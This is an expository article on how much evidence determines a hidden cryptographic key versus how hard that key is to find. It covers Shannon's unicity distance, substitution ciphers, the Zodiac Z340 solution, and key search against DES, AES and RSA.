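# Hidden Structure That Evidence Determines but No One Can Feasibly Find

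## What it means for evidence to determine something hidden, and to let it be found

In cryptography, statistics and machine learning, people often have evidence produced by something hidden. An encrypted message came from a secret key, a table of noisy measurements came from a simple rule, and the answers of a neural network came from the millions or billions of learned numbers that the program runs on. Whether the evidence fits only one candidate is a separate question from whether anyone can find that candidate. The clues in a printed sudoku, for example, permit exactly one completed grid, but the solver still has to work it out. That takes some minutes, whereas finding the key to a well-made cipher would take longer than the age of the universe with every published method.

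Evidence *determines* a hidden thing when an observer with that evidence and unlimited computing power would give one candidate a probability close to 1. The thing is *recoverable* when an observer with realistic time and computing power can find it from the same evidence. Counting can often settle whether the evidence contains enough information to determine the thing. Recovery depends on how much work it takes to find the thing, and most beliefs about its limits rest on unproved claims.

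### Theoretical and practical secrecy

The distinction between evidence that determines an answer and evidence that lets someone find it dates from 1949, when the mathematician Claude Shannon analysed ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. For theoretical secrecy, he asked whether an intercepted message has a unique solution, assuming an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. He then turned to practical secrecy, asking how much work it would take to find the solution when there is only one.

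Shannon described a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key. The sender picks a key, applies its transformation to the message (the plaintext) and sends the result (the ciphertext). The enemy knows the whole family and how likely the sender is to pick each key, but not which key the sender picked. Shannon defended this assumption by pointing out that uncertainty about the type of cipher can be treated as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types is in use, the three can be combined into one larger family, in which the first part of the key specifies the type. In ciphers and elsewhere, evidence can determine a mechanism only within some family of candidates, given some prior weights, so a claim that it does can be wrong because the family was too small.

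Before intercepting a message, the enemy has a prior probability for each key. Afterwards, Bayes' theorem gives each key a posterior probability, which is its prior times the probability of the plaintext it yields, divided by the sum of these products over all keys. If all keys are equally likely at first, their ranking depends only on how plausible each decryption is as English.

Shannon did this for the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has 26 keys, counting the shift of zero. He chose a text by opening a book and putting a pencil down at random. It landed in the middle of "increases", so the text began "creases to". He then calculated the probability of each of the 26 readings for one to five intercepted letters. The table gives his results, with the uncertainty converted from decimal digits into bits.

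| Letters intercepted | Probability of the right reading | Probability of its strongest rival | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After four letters, the most probable reading is still wrong. The fifth letter rules out all but the correct one. The last column gives the *equivocation*, Shannon's measure of the enemy's remaining uncertainty, calculated as the sum of −p log2 p over the posterior probabilities p. It is zero when one key has all the probability, and log2 26, about 4.7 bits, when all 26 keys are equally likely. Strictly, a cipher's equivocation is an average over all ciphertexts of a given length, but the column gives the values for a single cryptogram because Shannon found the full average too laborious to compute.

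### How much evidence fixes the key

When a cipher has trillions of keys, there are too many posteriors to list one by one. A shortcut is to use the language's *redundancy*, which is how much less information each letter carries than it would in random text. If all 26 letters were independent and equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits. English letters are much more predictable (a u nearly always follows a q) and are usually taken to carry 1.5 bits each. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy D.

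The figure of 3.2 bits is more a convention than a measurement. In 1949 Shannon used 0.7 decimal digits, or about 2.3 bits, based on statistical structure over some eight letters. *Revisiting Unicity Distance* (Lin, 2026) reports that his later experiments put the content of a letter between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a reader who knows the preceding hundred letters, which would make the redundancy somewhat larger than 3.2 bits.

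Now for the counting. There are 2^(4.7N) strings of N letters, and about 2^(1.5N) of them are sensible English. A random string is therefore sensible with probability 2^(−3.2N), or 2^(−ND) in general. Decrypt a ciphertext with a wrong key, and suppose that the result is no better than a random string. Write H(K) for the size of the key in bits, so that there are 2^H(K) keys and all but one of them are wrong. The expected number of wrong keys that nevertheless yield sensible text is

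(2^H(K) − 1) × 2^(−ND) ≈ 2^(H(K) − ND).

A wrong key that passes in this way is a *spurious key*. The expected number of spurious keys falls to one at N = H(K)/D letters, a length Shannon named the *unicity distance*. Each further letter of English divides the expected number by about nine, so it becomes negligible within a few letters, though it never reaches exactly zero. As Lin explains, the derivation assumes that all keys are equally likely, that all sensible texts are equally likely, and that each key scrambles the strings at random and independently of the other keys. No real cipher fully meets the last condition.

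For the Caesar shift, the key has 4.7 bits, so the formula gives 4.7/3.2, or about one and a half letters. That is plainly too low for the cryptogram above, which took five. At two letters the formula predicts 0.3 spurious keys, but Shannon's fragment still had thirteen rival readings with nonzero probability. Pommerening finds the same discrepancy in *Unicity Distance* and suspects that it comes from the inexact steps in the derivation, especially the estimate of how many short texts make sense.

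The table bears this out. The first letter lowered the equivocation by 0.6 bits, the second by 0.9 and the third by 1.2, all well short of the long-run figure of 3.2. That figure depends on spelling, grammar and sense that stretch over many letters, and an enemy who has seen two letters has hardly any such context to use. Shannon's estimates for these lengths, which evidently allow for that, are much closer. They give 1.8 bits against an actual 2.0 at three letters, and 0.5 against 0.9 at four. Some of the remaining error is luck, because the formula gives an average over messages and a particular short message may be easier or harder to identify.

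Shannon also proved a limit that does not assume an idealised cipher. In any system with as many possible ciphertexts as messages, which covers most ciphers, N intercepted letters cannot lower the equivocation of the key by more than the total redundancy of N letters of the message. If the message's letters are independent and equally likely, it has no redundancy. Every shift of it is then an equally likely text, and the enemy learns nothing about the key from any amount of ciphertext. The one-time pad, whose random key is as long as the message, also defeats an enemy with unlimited computing power, because each new letter uses a new piece of key, which adds more uncertainty than the letter's redundancy can remove.

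### When different descriptions count as one

The phrase "only one candidate" needs qualifying, because two keys may describe the same mechanism. If a cipher machine has a switch that does nothing, every setting comes in two versions that no evidence could tell apart, and the difference doesn't matter. When different keys encrypt identically, Pommerening replaces the nominal key size with an *effective key length*.

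Shannon had a broader notion, calling two ciphers R and S similar if a fixed, reversible step A turns one into the other, so that R = AS. Anyone who can break S can then break R by first undoing A. For example, a cipher that replaces letters with letters is similar to one that replaces letters with arbitrary symbols, and the Caesar cipher is similar to its version with a reversed alphabet. So evidence determines a mechanism once it leaves a single class of equivalent descriptions, even if that class contains several ways to write the mechanism down.

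Two mechanisms can agree on all the evidence so far without being equivalent. Suppose that several letters of the alphabet never occur in a message. Substitution keys that differ only in how they treat those letters produce the same ciphertext, and, as Lin points out, even someone who has both the message and its ciphertext cannot choose among them. The keys will still give different results on a later message that contains the missing letters. A ciphertext can therefore determine the plaintext without determining the whole key. Whether a case counts as determined depends on whether the observer wants to know the message, the mechanism's behaviour on every possible input, or its inner workings.

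### The labour of finding it

Shannon measured a cipher's practical secrecy by its *work characteristic*, the average work (in man-hours, say) needed to find the key from N letters of ciphertext. Near the unicity distance, where there is barely enough ciphertext to determine the key, finding it takes a lot of work. More ciphertext reduces the work towards a minimum above zero, which differs greatly between ciphers with the same number of keys.

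The difficulty of finding a key depends largely on whether parts of it can be tested separately. Shannon compared the search to using a balance to find one slightly light coin among 27. Weighing nine coins against nine others shows which group of nine contains the light one, and three weighings are enough to find it. Similarly, if each test halves the set of remaining keys, finding a key of n bits takes about n tests. If each test can rule out only one complete key, the search takes on the order of 2^n tests. For a 100-bit key, that means on the order of 2^100 tests instead of about 100, which is too many to carry out. Shannon therefore advised designers to use a considerable amount of the key in enciphering each small piece of the message, so that an enemy cannot test a small part of the key by itself.

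Computer scientists later put the contrast in general terms. They call a procedure *efficient* if its running time stays below some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^2 or n^3; 2^n eventually outgrows every such power. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) defined a *one-way function* as a function f that is easy to compute for any input x, but for which, given almost any output y, it is infeasible to find an x with f(x) = y. They distinguished this from the ordinary mathematical sense in which a function has no inverse because several inputs share an output. A one-way function may give each input a different output, and so lose no information.

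Diffie and Hellman's leading example was to raise a fixed number to the power X and keep only the remainder after division by a large prime. With a suitable fixed number, the remainder determines X. For a 200-bit prime, computing the remainder takes at most 400 multiplications, while the best method they knew for recovering X from it took about 2^100 operations. Mathematicians have since found much faster methods, and designers now use far larger primes.

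That history is a reason for caution about *hardness assumptions*, which are unproved claims that no efficient method solves a given problem. Shannon had already suggested building a cipher so that breaking it requires solving a problem "known to be laborious". In practice, people infer that a problem is laborious because everyone who has tried to find an efficient method has failed.

### Telling two sources apart

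An observer who cannot find a key might still be able to detect that one exists, and the theory of indistinguishability concerns this more modest aim. It compares two sources that produce strings of bits, with a size parameter n that can grow. In *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*, Goldreich (1990) calls the sources *statistically different* if the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each string add up to more than 1/n^c, for some constant c and all large n. He calls them *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient test returns "yes" at nearly the same rate on both, meaning that for every constant c the gap between the rates is below 1/n^c once n is large enough.

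If pseudorandom generators exist, they show how evidence can determine its source without letting an efficient observer find it. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose it stretches n bits into 2n, so that it can produce at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible strings. Given a string from either the generator or coin tosses, an observer with unlimited computing power can try every seed and look for a match. Coin tosses would match by chance with probability at most 2^(−n), so the string almost completely determines which source produced it, but an efficient observer can do hardly better than guess.

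Goldreich proved that pairs of this kind that can be generated efficiently exist exactly when pseudorandom generators exist, and other researchers had already shown that pseudorandom generators exist exactly when one-way functions do. So for sources that a person could actually build, the gap between the unlimited and the efficient observer exists exactly when one-way functions do. The efficiency condition is essential because without it, a counting argument proves that such pairs exist without any unproven assumption, but nobody could feasibly run those sources.

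### Why unrecoverability is conditional

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science. P is the class of problems that an efficient procedure can solve, and NP is the class whose solutions an efficient procedure can check, as with a completed sudoku. Finding the key of an ordinary cipher is in NP because, given a message and its encryption, one can check a proposed key by encrypting the message and comparing the results. Diffie and Hellman concluded that breaking a cipher whose legitimate use is efficient can never be harder than solving a problem in NP.

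If P equals NP, we can find the key efficiently, one bit at a time. We first ask whether some key that begins with 0 fits the evidence. This question is in NP, because if the answer is yes, a suitable key proves it and can be checked quickly. An efficient procedure can therefore answer it, which gives us the first bit. We then ask whether some key that begins with that bit followed by 0 fits, and so on, recovering an n-bit key in n questions. P = NP plays the role here that the balance played in the coin puzzle. There would then be no one-way functions or pseudorandom generators.

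So if no efficient method can find some easily checked key, then P ≠ NP. The converse does not hold, because P ≠ NP would mean only that some problems in NP are hard in the worst case, whereas a cipher has to be hard to break in the typical case, when users pick their keys at random. Diffie and Hellman noted this gap in 1976, and no one has closed it.

It is easier to prove that evidence determines something hidden than to prove that no one can feasibly find it. Diffie and Hellman observed that in a public-key system, where each user publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret, the published information always determines which of a finite number of candidates is the secret key, so an observer with unlimited computing power could find it by searching. Proving this kind of determination takes a count or a few lines of algebra, while proving that no one can feasibly recover the secret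 takes a theorem about every possible algorithm.

Whether P equals NP remains an open question. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a Czech report, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs on 23 November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Both companies supplied versions that a computer can check, but there was no public record of a full review by human mathematicians, and the result does not imply P ≠ NP. A proof that P = NP would not necessarily let anyone break encryption. Nicky Mouha, a former expert at the US standards institute NIST, points out in RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*, a Polish report, that an attacker would still need a fast enough algorithm. An algorithm with a running time of n^100 is polynomial but too slow to be useful.

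### Four combinations

Determination and recovery can combine in four ways, including recovery without determination. When the evidence leaves many candidates, nobody can recover the original, but sometimes any candidate that fits will serve. For example, a computer that stores f(password) instead of the password will admit anyone who types an input with the right value of f, even if it isn't the password the user chose.

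In an example from Diffie and Hellman, somebody secretly picks some of 100 known 32-bit numbers and publishes their sum. There are 2^100 possible selections and fewer than 2^39 possible sums, so each sum comes from more than 2^61 selections on average, and no amount of computing will reveal which one was picked. But a computer can feasibly find a selection that gives the right sum, in about 2^38 tries.

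| Does the evidence determine it? | Can a realistic observer find it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The shift of a Caesar cipher, from a sentence of ciphertext: 26 trials suffice |
| Yes | Not by any known method | The key of a modern cipher such as AES, from a few blocks of text and their encryption |
| No | No | A message under a one-time pad: every message of the same length fits |
| No | Only a substitute that works equally well | The selection behind a published sum of 32-bit numbers |

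## Letter-substitution ciphers: determined by a few dozen letters and usually solvable

An enemy can break a Caesar cipher by trying all 26 keys. Simple substitution ciphers, the kind found in puzzle books, have too many keys for that, but amateurs still solve them with a pencil. The key is a shuffled alphabet that gives each letter its own substitute, so every a in the message might become P and every b might become L. There are 26 choices for a, 25 for b, and so on, which makes 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, keys.

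### How many letters fix the key

The key has log2(26!) = 88.4 bits. Dividing by the redundancy of English, 3.2 bits per letter, gives a unicity distance of about 28 letters. Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, finds that this agrees well with solvers' experience. Shannon similarly reported that a 30-letter cryptogram nearly always has a single solution, while for a 20-letter one it is usually easy to find several. With only eight letters, about one in eight sensible eight-letter sequences fit the cryptogram.

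In the summary of his paper, Shannon gives log10(26!) as "about 20" decimal digits and divides it by a redundancy of 0.7 digits per letter to get about 30 letters. The 20 looks wrong, because log10(26!) is 26.6, which would give 38 letters, and Shannon uses 26.3 later in the paper. A simple misprint would not explain the 20, because his answer of 30 follows from it.

The likely explanation is a correction Shannon makes later, because a short message does not use the whole key. A 30-letter passage of English typically contains about 15 different letters. There are 26!/11!, or about 10^19, ways to assign substitutes to 15 letters, so the message uses only about 19 digits of key. Dividing 19 by 0.7 gives 27 letters, the figure Shannon reaches in that later section after counting the different letters in typical passages. He does not say that the 20 in his summary comes from this correction,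 but it is about what the correction yields.

The close agreement between 28 and 27 is partly luck, because two errors in the modern calculation roughly cancel. It counts the whole key and uses the long-run redundancy, and both are too large for so short a text.

### Testing the key a piece at a time

Shannon showed how hopeless it is to try whole keys one by one by imagining an electronic device that tests one every microsecond. He expected it to reach the right key about halfway through, after 3 × 10^12 years. The correct figure is about twice that, since half of 26! is about 2 × 10^26 keys, which would take 6.4 × 10^12 years to test. He seems to have taken 26! itself to be 2 × 10^26 and then halved it. Either way, the search would last hundreds of times the age of the universe.

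If each test halved the remaining keys, about 88 tests would be enough to find the right one, and each would yield one bit of information about the key. Testing a single complete key almost always fails and yields only about 10^−25 bits.

The regularities of English provide rough tests for eliminating keys, though nobody has a set of 88 tests that each halve the remaining keys exactly. Suppose the enemy has 200 letters of ciphertext and guesses that Q stands for e. About 12.7% of the letters in ordinary English are e, so there should be about 25 Qs. If there are only two, the guess is almost certainly wrong, and the enemy can reject all 25! (about 10^25) keys that contain it without guessing what any other letter stands for.

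The cipher is weak because a solver can work out the key in parts. There are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible whole keys. If a solver could confirm each letter before going on to the next, they would need at most 26 + 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 351 checks.

In practice a solver tests many letters together. Shannon divided the alphabet into four groups by frequency, containing two, nine, nine and six letters, and judged that in a 200-letter cryptogram few letters, if any, would fall outside their group. Counting how often each letter appears then leaves 2! × 9! × 9! × 6! keys, or about 2 × 10^14. This narrows the possible keys as much as 41 of the 88 ideal tests would.

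The neighbours of each letter provide further checks. In *Decipherment*, a tutorial for computational linguists, Knight (2013) solves a cryptogram of 92 letters that keeps the spaces between words. Rare cipher letters are probably consonants, and letters that often stand next to them are probably vowels, which suggests that K, Q, T and Y are vowels. He takes K to be a, because it also occurs as a word by itself, and Q to be e. He then tries T as o, but this puts "ao" in the middle of two words, so he makes Y the o instead. The word RLQQIQ now has the pattern "--ee-e", which could be "freeze". That supplies f, r and z and reveals parts of other words. Later, "no re-air" becomes "to re-air" and then "to repair", and the rest follows quickly. The message is a joke about a repairman who offers to freeze a customer's car until future mechanics can mend it.

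Knight's two wrong guesses (T as o and C as n) did little harm because he could detect each one while most of the key was still blank. The message uses only 20 letters, so 6! = 720 different keys give the same reading.

Computer programs can do this kind of search systematically. Corlett and Penn (2013), in *Why Letter Substitution Puzzles are Not Hard to Solve*, analyse one that extends a key letter by letter. If a partial key fixes five cipher letters, for example, the program uses the frequencies of three-letter sequences in English to find the most probable text compatible with those five. No completion of the key can give a more probable text, so if this text is less probable than the best full solution, the program never needs to examine any of the 21! completions.

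In the worst case, the number of partial keys to examine still grows exponentially with the size of the alphabet. Corlett and Penn attribute the program's speed on real text to the low entropy of natural language, meaning that each letter is fairly predictable from those before it. They prove that for long enough texts, the number of partial keys examined is, with high probability, at most exponential in the *cross-entropy*, a measure of how poorly the program's model of English predicts the actual message.

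English makes the cipher easier to solve because its redundancy shows up in single letters and short sequences, so a solver can test part of the key without knowing the rest. Shannon imagined a language without such patterns, whose meaningful messages, all 1,000 letters long, were a random selection from all strings of that length. If there were as many of them as there are English texts of 1,000 letters, the redundancy would be the same, and a cryptogram would still determine its key. But no letter would be more common than another and no pair of letters would be typical, so a solver could judge only complete decryptions. Shannon thought that even a simple cipher would then require something close to a search through whole keys. In modern ciphers, every part of the output depends on the whole key, so a solver can't test the key piece by piece.

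### Why more text means less work

Letter frequencies are little help when the text is too short to measure them. Thirty letters of English contain on average about 3.8 e's, give or take 1.8, and about 2.7 t's, give or take 1.6, so the most common letter in the cipher may well stand for neither. In 1,000 letters there are about 127 e's, give or take 11, and about 91 t's, give or take 9, so a solver can usually tell the two apart by counting.

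The labour in Shannon's work characteristic falls as the cryptogram gets longer. Just past the unicity distance, every check on a fragment of the key is unreliable, so the solver has to follow up many false leads. More text makes the checks reliable, and the labour levels off once further text would no longer make them easier to apply. Below the unicity distance, the solver instead has to find all the plausible solutions and work out how probable each is.

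Shannon sketched the curve for simple substitution without giving numbers. He expected the Vigenère cipher, which applies a repeating series of Caesar shifts, to take much more labour to break than simple substitution, even with a key of the same size.

### The one-time pad

All of this labour assumes that there is a single solution to find, but a message encrypted with a one-time pad, which Shannon knew as the Vernam system, has many possible solutions. The sender shifts each letter of the message by its own random amount and never uses the list of shifts again. If the enemy intercepts MQZB, the message could be "stay" with shifts of 20, 23, 25 and 3, or "flee" with shifts of 7, 5, 21 and 23. Both lists are equally likely, as is the list that yields any other four-letter word, so the interception should not change the enemy's opinion about the message at all. Shannon called this perfect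 secrecy.

Trying every key of a one-time pad would only produce a list of every possible message. At 28 letters, roughly the length at which a simple substitution cipher starts to have a unique solution, the pad still allows about 2^(1.5 × 28), or 4 × 10^12, sensible English readings. This number grows with more ciphertext, so Pommerening assigns the pad an infinite unicity distance.

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages. Every message must be able to produce any ciphertext the enemy might see, and turning one message into different ciphertexts takes different keys. The key must also be random, which it is not in a *running-key* cipher, where the shifts come from a passage of ordinary prose as long as the message. The message and the key passage each contain about 1.5 bits of uncertainty per letter, or about 3 bits together, while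 a letter of ciphertext can carry 4.7. So the ciphertext can determine both, and Shannon noted that such ciphers usually do have unique solutions.

### The Zodiac killer's 340-character cipher

A murderer who called himself the Zodiac killed at least five people in northern California in the late 1960s and sent ciphers to newspapers. He mailed the first, of 408 characters, on 31 July 1969, and a married couple, Donald and Bettye Harden, solved it in about a week. That cipher was a *homophonic* substitution, in which the writer can alternate between several symbols for a common letter so that no symbol stands out by its frequency. On 8 November he mailed another, now called Z340, with 340 characters in 20 rows of 17. An American software engineer, an Australian mathematician and a Belgian programmer solved it 51 years later and describe their work in *The Solution of the Zodiac Killer's 340-Character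 Cipher* (Oranchak, Blake and Van Eycke, 2024).

Z340 uses 63 different symbols, each of which could stand for any of 26 letters. That gives 26^63 substitution keys, or about 296 bits, and a unicity distance of about 92 letters. The killer also rearranged the message, a step known as transposition. Von zur Gathen, in *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher*, estimates that the rearrangement and the division of the grid into sections add 22 bits to the key, and that misspellings, filler and slips add a generous 244. He puts the unicity distance between 80 and 152. He divides by 3.7 bits per symbol because he treats each cipher symbol as carrying the information of a free choice among 63. Dividing by the 3.2 bits used so far would give a range of about 92 to 176. Both ranges are well below the ciphertext's 340 symbols, so by either calculation the ciphertext determined the message.

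The rearrangement adds only 22 bits, or about seven letters of unicity distance, yet it delayed the solution for half a century. Programs that solve homophonic ciphers start with a random key, change it a little at a time, and keep the changes that make short sequences of letters look more like English. This works only if neighbouring symbols in the cipher come from neighbouring letters in the message. In a rearranged text they do not, so assigning a symbol its correct letter may not improve the score. Counting single symbols doesn't help either, because the homophones even out their frequencies. The solver therefore seems to need the right rearrangement before testing any of the substitution, but to be unable to recognise that rearrangement until most of the substitution is known.

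The FBI already suspected in 1969 that Z340 was more than a substitution cipher, and tried combining the key of the first cipher with various rearrangements. Oranchak and colleagues recount that two researchers reported in 2013 that their program could break many artificial ciphers built to resemble Z340, but not Z340 itself, and concluded that Z340 was probably not a plain homophonic cipher. Others then tried substitution combined with shuffled columns, but this also failed, and nobody knew which kind of rearrangement to look for.

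A way to test the rearrangement without knowing the substitution eventually helped. Common letter pairs such as "th" recur in English, so some pairs of symbols should also recur when the symbols are in the right order. In 2015 Van Eycke and a member of an online forum independently counted repeated pairs of symbols a fixed distance apart and found a peak at a distance of 19.

| Symbols compared | Repeated pairs |
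|---|---|
| Z340 after random shuffling (average) | 20 |
| Z340, adjacent symbols | 25 |
| Artificial homophonic ciphers of the same length, adjacent symbols (average) | 34.5 |
| Z340, symbols 19 places apart | 37 |

The next highest count at any distance was 30. The peak could have been a coincidence, since enthusiasts had looked for many patterns in Z340, and Oranchak and colleagues warn of this danger. But it pointed to a diagonal reading order.

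Blake enumerated billions of possible rearrangements and kept those with many repeated pairs. He and Oranchak ran the survivors through solving programs, one of which, AZdecrypt, can solve up to 200 ordinary homophonic ciphers per second. They later added versions that cut the grid into sections. Nothing seemed to work at first, but they feared they had overlooked a success among so many results. On 2 December 2020 they began running all 655,088 variants again, now scoring sequences of six letters instead of five. By the next day, one variant had produced the phrases "hope you are", "trying to catch me" and "the gas chamber" amid much gibberish.

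This variant split the grid into the first nine rows, the next nine, and each of the last two rows on its own. Within each section, the reader repeatedly moves one row down and two columns to the right, wrapping round at the edges. Oranchak ran the first section separately and got nonsense. Its 153 symbols are well above the 92 needed to determine a substitution, but 63 of them were different, so the program had few repetitions to work with. He then fixed the three phrases in place, which settled 27 of the 63 different symbols and 83 of the 153 letters, and the program quickly found most of the rest. The solvers later discovered that AZdecrypt could solve this section without the phrases if it scored sequences of at least seven letters. Whether the program could solve the 153 symbols unaided therefore depended on how it scored letter sequences, as one would expect in the part of the work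 characteristic where finding the solution takes a lot of work.

The killer's mistakes made the cipher harder to solve. In the second section he skipped a symbol in one row and left the words "life is" out of the rearrangement, and in the last two rows he wrote some words backwards. Van Eycke had proposed nearly the right reading order in May 2020, but AZdecrypt found nothing because of these errors. In the finished text, the killer denies being the man who phoned a television programme that October and said he did not want to go to the gas chamber. He boasts that he does not fear it. The FBI confirmed the solution on 11 December. The message does not reveal the killer's name.

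The unicity calculation supports this solution only because the rearrangement follows a short rule. There are about 2^2374 ways to rearrange 340 symbols. If a solver may use any of them, the key has about 2,670 bits. But 340 letters of English have only 1,088 bits of redundancy, so a vast number of false solutions will fit. Several earlier claimed solutions rearranged letters freely. The FBI said of one, published in 1986, that "any random selection of words could be arranged to be as 'logical'".

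Two of the killer's later ciphers remain unsolved, and more computing power is unlikely to change that. One has 13 characters and follows the words "My name is". Oranchak and colleagues report that people have proposed thousands of readings for it, with no known way to test them. The other has 32 characters, 29 of them different. Even if it is a plain substitution, more than ten billion sensible readings would fit, because the key has 136 bits and the text has only about 102 bits of redundancy.

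## Modern ciphers: keys fixed by two blocks or by a public number

The Zodiac's 340 symbols were more than enough to determine his message, but the cipher went unsolved for 51 years. With modern ciphers, less evidence determines the key, yet the key is harder to find. Two short blocks of text are enough to determine the key in AES, which encrypts most web traffic, but no published method can find that key in a realistic time. In RSA, which computers use to sign data and exchange keys, the public key alone determines the private one.

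### How many blocks fix the key

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977. DES turns a 64-bit block (eight characters of ordinary computer text) into another 64-bit block, using a 56-bit key. Its successor from 2001, the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, works on 128-bit blocks with a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

Suppose an enemy has one block of plaintext and its encryption, as often happens because many files and messages open with a standard header. If a wrong DES key scrambles the plaintext at random, it produces the right ciphertext with probability 2^(−64). There are about 2^56 wrong keys, so the expected number of spurious keys, meaning wrong keys that fit the pair, is 2^(−8), or about 0.004. One pair therefore nearly always determines the key. AES-128 has 128-bit keys and 128-bit blocks, so one pair leaves one spurious key on average, and it leaves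 none about 37% of the time. A second pair almost certainly rules out any wrong keys that remain.

| Cipher | Spurious keys expected after one pair | After two pairs | After three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES (56-bit key, 64-bit block) | 2^(−8) | 2^(−72) | 2^(−136) |
| AES-128 (128-bit key, 128-bit block) | 1 | 2^(−128) | 2^(−256) |
| AES-256 (256-bit key, 128-bit block) | 2^128 | 1 | 2^(−128) |

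An enemy who knows only that the message is in English needs slightly more. Computers usually store each character in 8 bits, but English carries only about 1.5 bits of information per character. The redundancy is therefore 6.5 bits per character, and 128/6.5, or about 20, characters determine an AES-128 key. Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, gives 18.8 characters for a 128-bit key and 8.2 for DES. His figures imply a redundancy of 6.8 bits, so he must have assumed that English carries only 1.2 bits per character. AES encrypts text in blocks of 16 characters. One block of English leaves about 2^24, or 17 million, spurious keys, and two blocks leave essentially none.

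As with the Caesar cipher, though, the ciphertext alone provides no information about the encryption key if the plaintext has no redundancy, for example because the plaintext is another random key.

### Removing the partial checks

The solver of a newspaper cryptogram can confirm one letter before trying the next. Shannon proposed two techniques for hiding the regularities that make this possible, and Schneier describes these techniques as the basis of modern cipher design. *Confusion* obscures the relationship between plaintext and ciphertext, usually by substitution. *Diffusion* spreads the plaintext's redundancy across the ciphertext, so that no small part shows much of it.

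AES alternates the two. It arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a four-by-four grid and repeats a procedure called a round. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, shifts the rows of the grid by different amounts, mixes the four bytes in each column, and adds 128 bits derived from the key. After two rounds, every byte of the result depends on every byte of the original block. AES-128 has ten rounds, the last of which skips the mixing.

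As a result, changing one bit of the key changes about 64 of the 128 output bits, with no visible pattern. Decrypting with a key that has 127 bits right and one wrong gives a block that looks as random as if every bit of the key had been guessed. A program like those that solved Z340, which improve the key a little at a time, would find no improvement until it guessed the whole key by chance.

With fewer rounds, the enemy could again check guesses at part of the key. Suppose AES had only four rounds and the enemy could get blocks of their choice encrypted. They pick 256 blocks that are identical except in one byte, which takes each of its 256 possible values once. After three rounds, the 256 results still add up to zero in every byte position under XOR, a form of bitwise addition. The enemy can't see these intermediate results, but they can guess one byte of the fourth round's key, undo that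 round in a single position, and check whether the sum is zero. A wrong guess passes about once in 256 times, so a second set of blocks usually rules it out. The key for that round has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the enemy has 4,096 guesses to test instead of 2^128 keys.

Attackers can extend such patterns over a few more rounds, but the work required rises steeply. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an improved attack of this kind, which the company's researchers found using its language model Claude Mythos Preview. The attack applies to a seven-round version of AES-128, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* (2026). The speed-up was between 200 and 800 times, and the work cost about $100,000, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic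 algorithms*. A factor of 800 takes fewer than ten bits off the effective key length, and the attack doesn't work on the full ten rounds that real systems use.

### What it costs to search for an AES key

On average, an exhaustive search finds a 128-bit key after 2^127 tries. A machine that tested a billion billion keys per second would need about 5 trillion years, or nearly 400 times the age of the universe.

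The best published attacks on the full cipher hardly change this. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger found one that takes the equivalent of 2^126.1 encryptions, against 2^128 for trying every key. It still goes through all the keys but saves work by reusing parts of the calculation that related keys share, and it needs the encryptions of 2^88 chosen blocks. In 2014 Bogdanov and three other colleagues published a version that takes 2^126.67 encryptions but needs just two known blocks, the number needed to determine the key. Their fastest variant takes 2^125.56 but needs the encryption of every possible block, and anyone who had all those encryptions could read every message by looking it up.

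So more evidence reduces the work of finding the key, as Shannon's work characteristic suggests, but for AES it does so only slightly. Going from two blocks to all 2^128 roughly halves the work.

### DES and faster hardware

DES has the same general design as AES, and for most purposes the best attack is also to try every key. Its weakness is that it has only 2^56 keys. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine with a million chips could try them all in about a day.

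In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, built a smaller machine for under $250,000. Its 1,856 custom chips tested about 90 billion keys per second, fast enough to try every possible key in nine days. That July it found the key to a public challenge message in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys.

The machine could also work on ciphertext alone, using a crude test for sensible text. It decrypted one block with each key and checked whether all eight bytes were plausible characters, such as letters, digits and punctuation. If a quarter of the 256 byte values count as plausible, one wrong key in 65,536 passes. Applying the same test to a second block leaves about 17 million of the 2^56 keys, which an ordinary computer can examine more carefully.

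The price of hardware fell between 1977 and 1998, but the way to find a DES key was still the obvious one of trying every possible key. Two blocks of DES text had always been enough to determine the key.

Four years earlier, Mitsuru Matsui, a cryptographer at Mitsubishi Electric, had found a DES key with a cleverer algorithm that needed far more evidence. He had discovered that certain sets of plaintext, ciphertext and key bits add up to an even number slightly more or less than half the time. This gives a weak, partial check on the key, and he needed 2^43 known blocks, or about 70 terabytes of plaintext, to make it reliable. His experiment took twelve workstations 50 days. The check was useless to someone with only a few blocks, for whom exhaustive search was the only option.

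### RSA: a key fixed before any message

In symmetric ciphers such as DES and AES, both parties share the key, and the enemy learns about it only through their messages. In RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, the evidence about the private key is public from the start. The key's owner chooses two large primes p and q and publishes their product N, the *modulus*, with an exponent e. Anyone can encrypt a number m by raising it to the power e and keeping the remainder after division by N. The owner decrypts the result by raising it to a private power d and again keeping the remainder.

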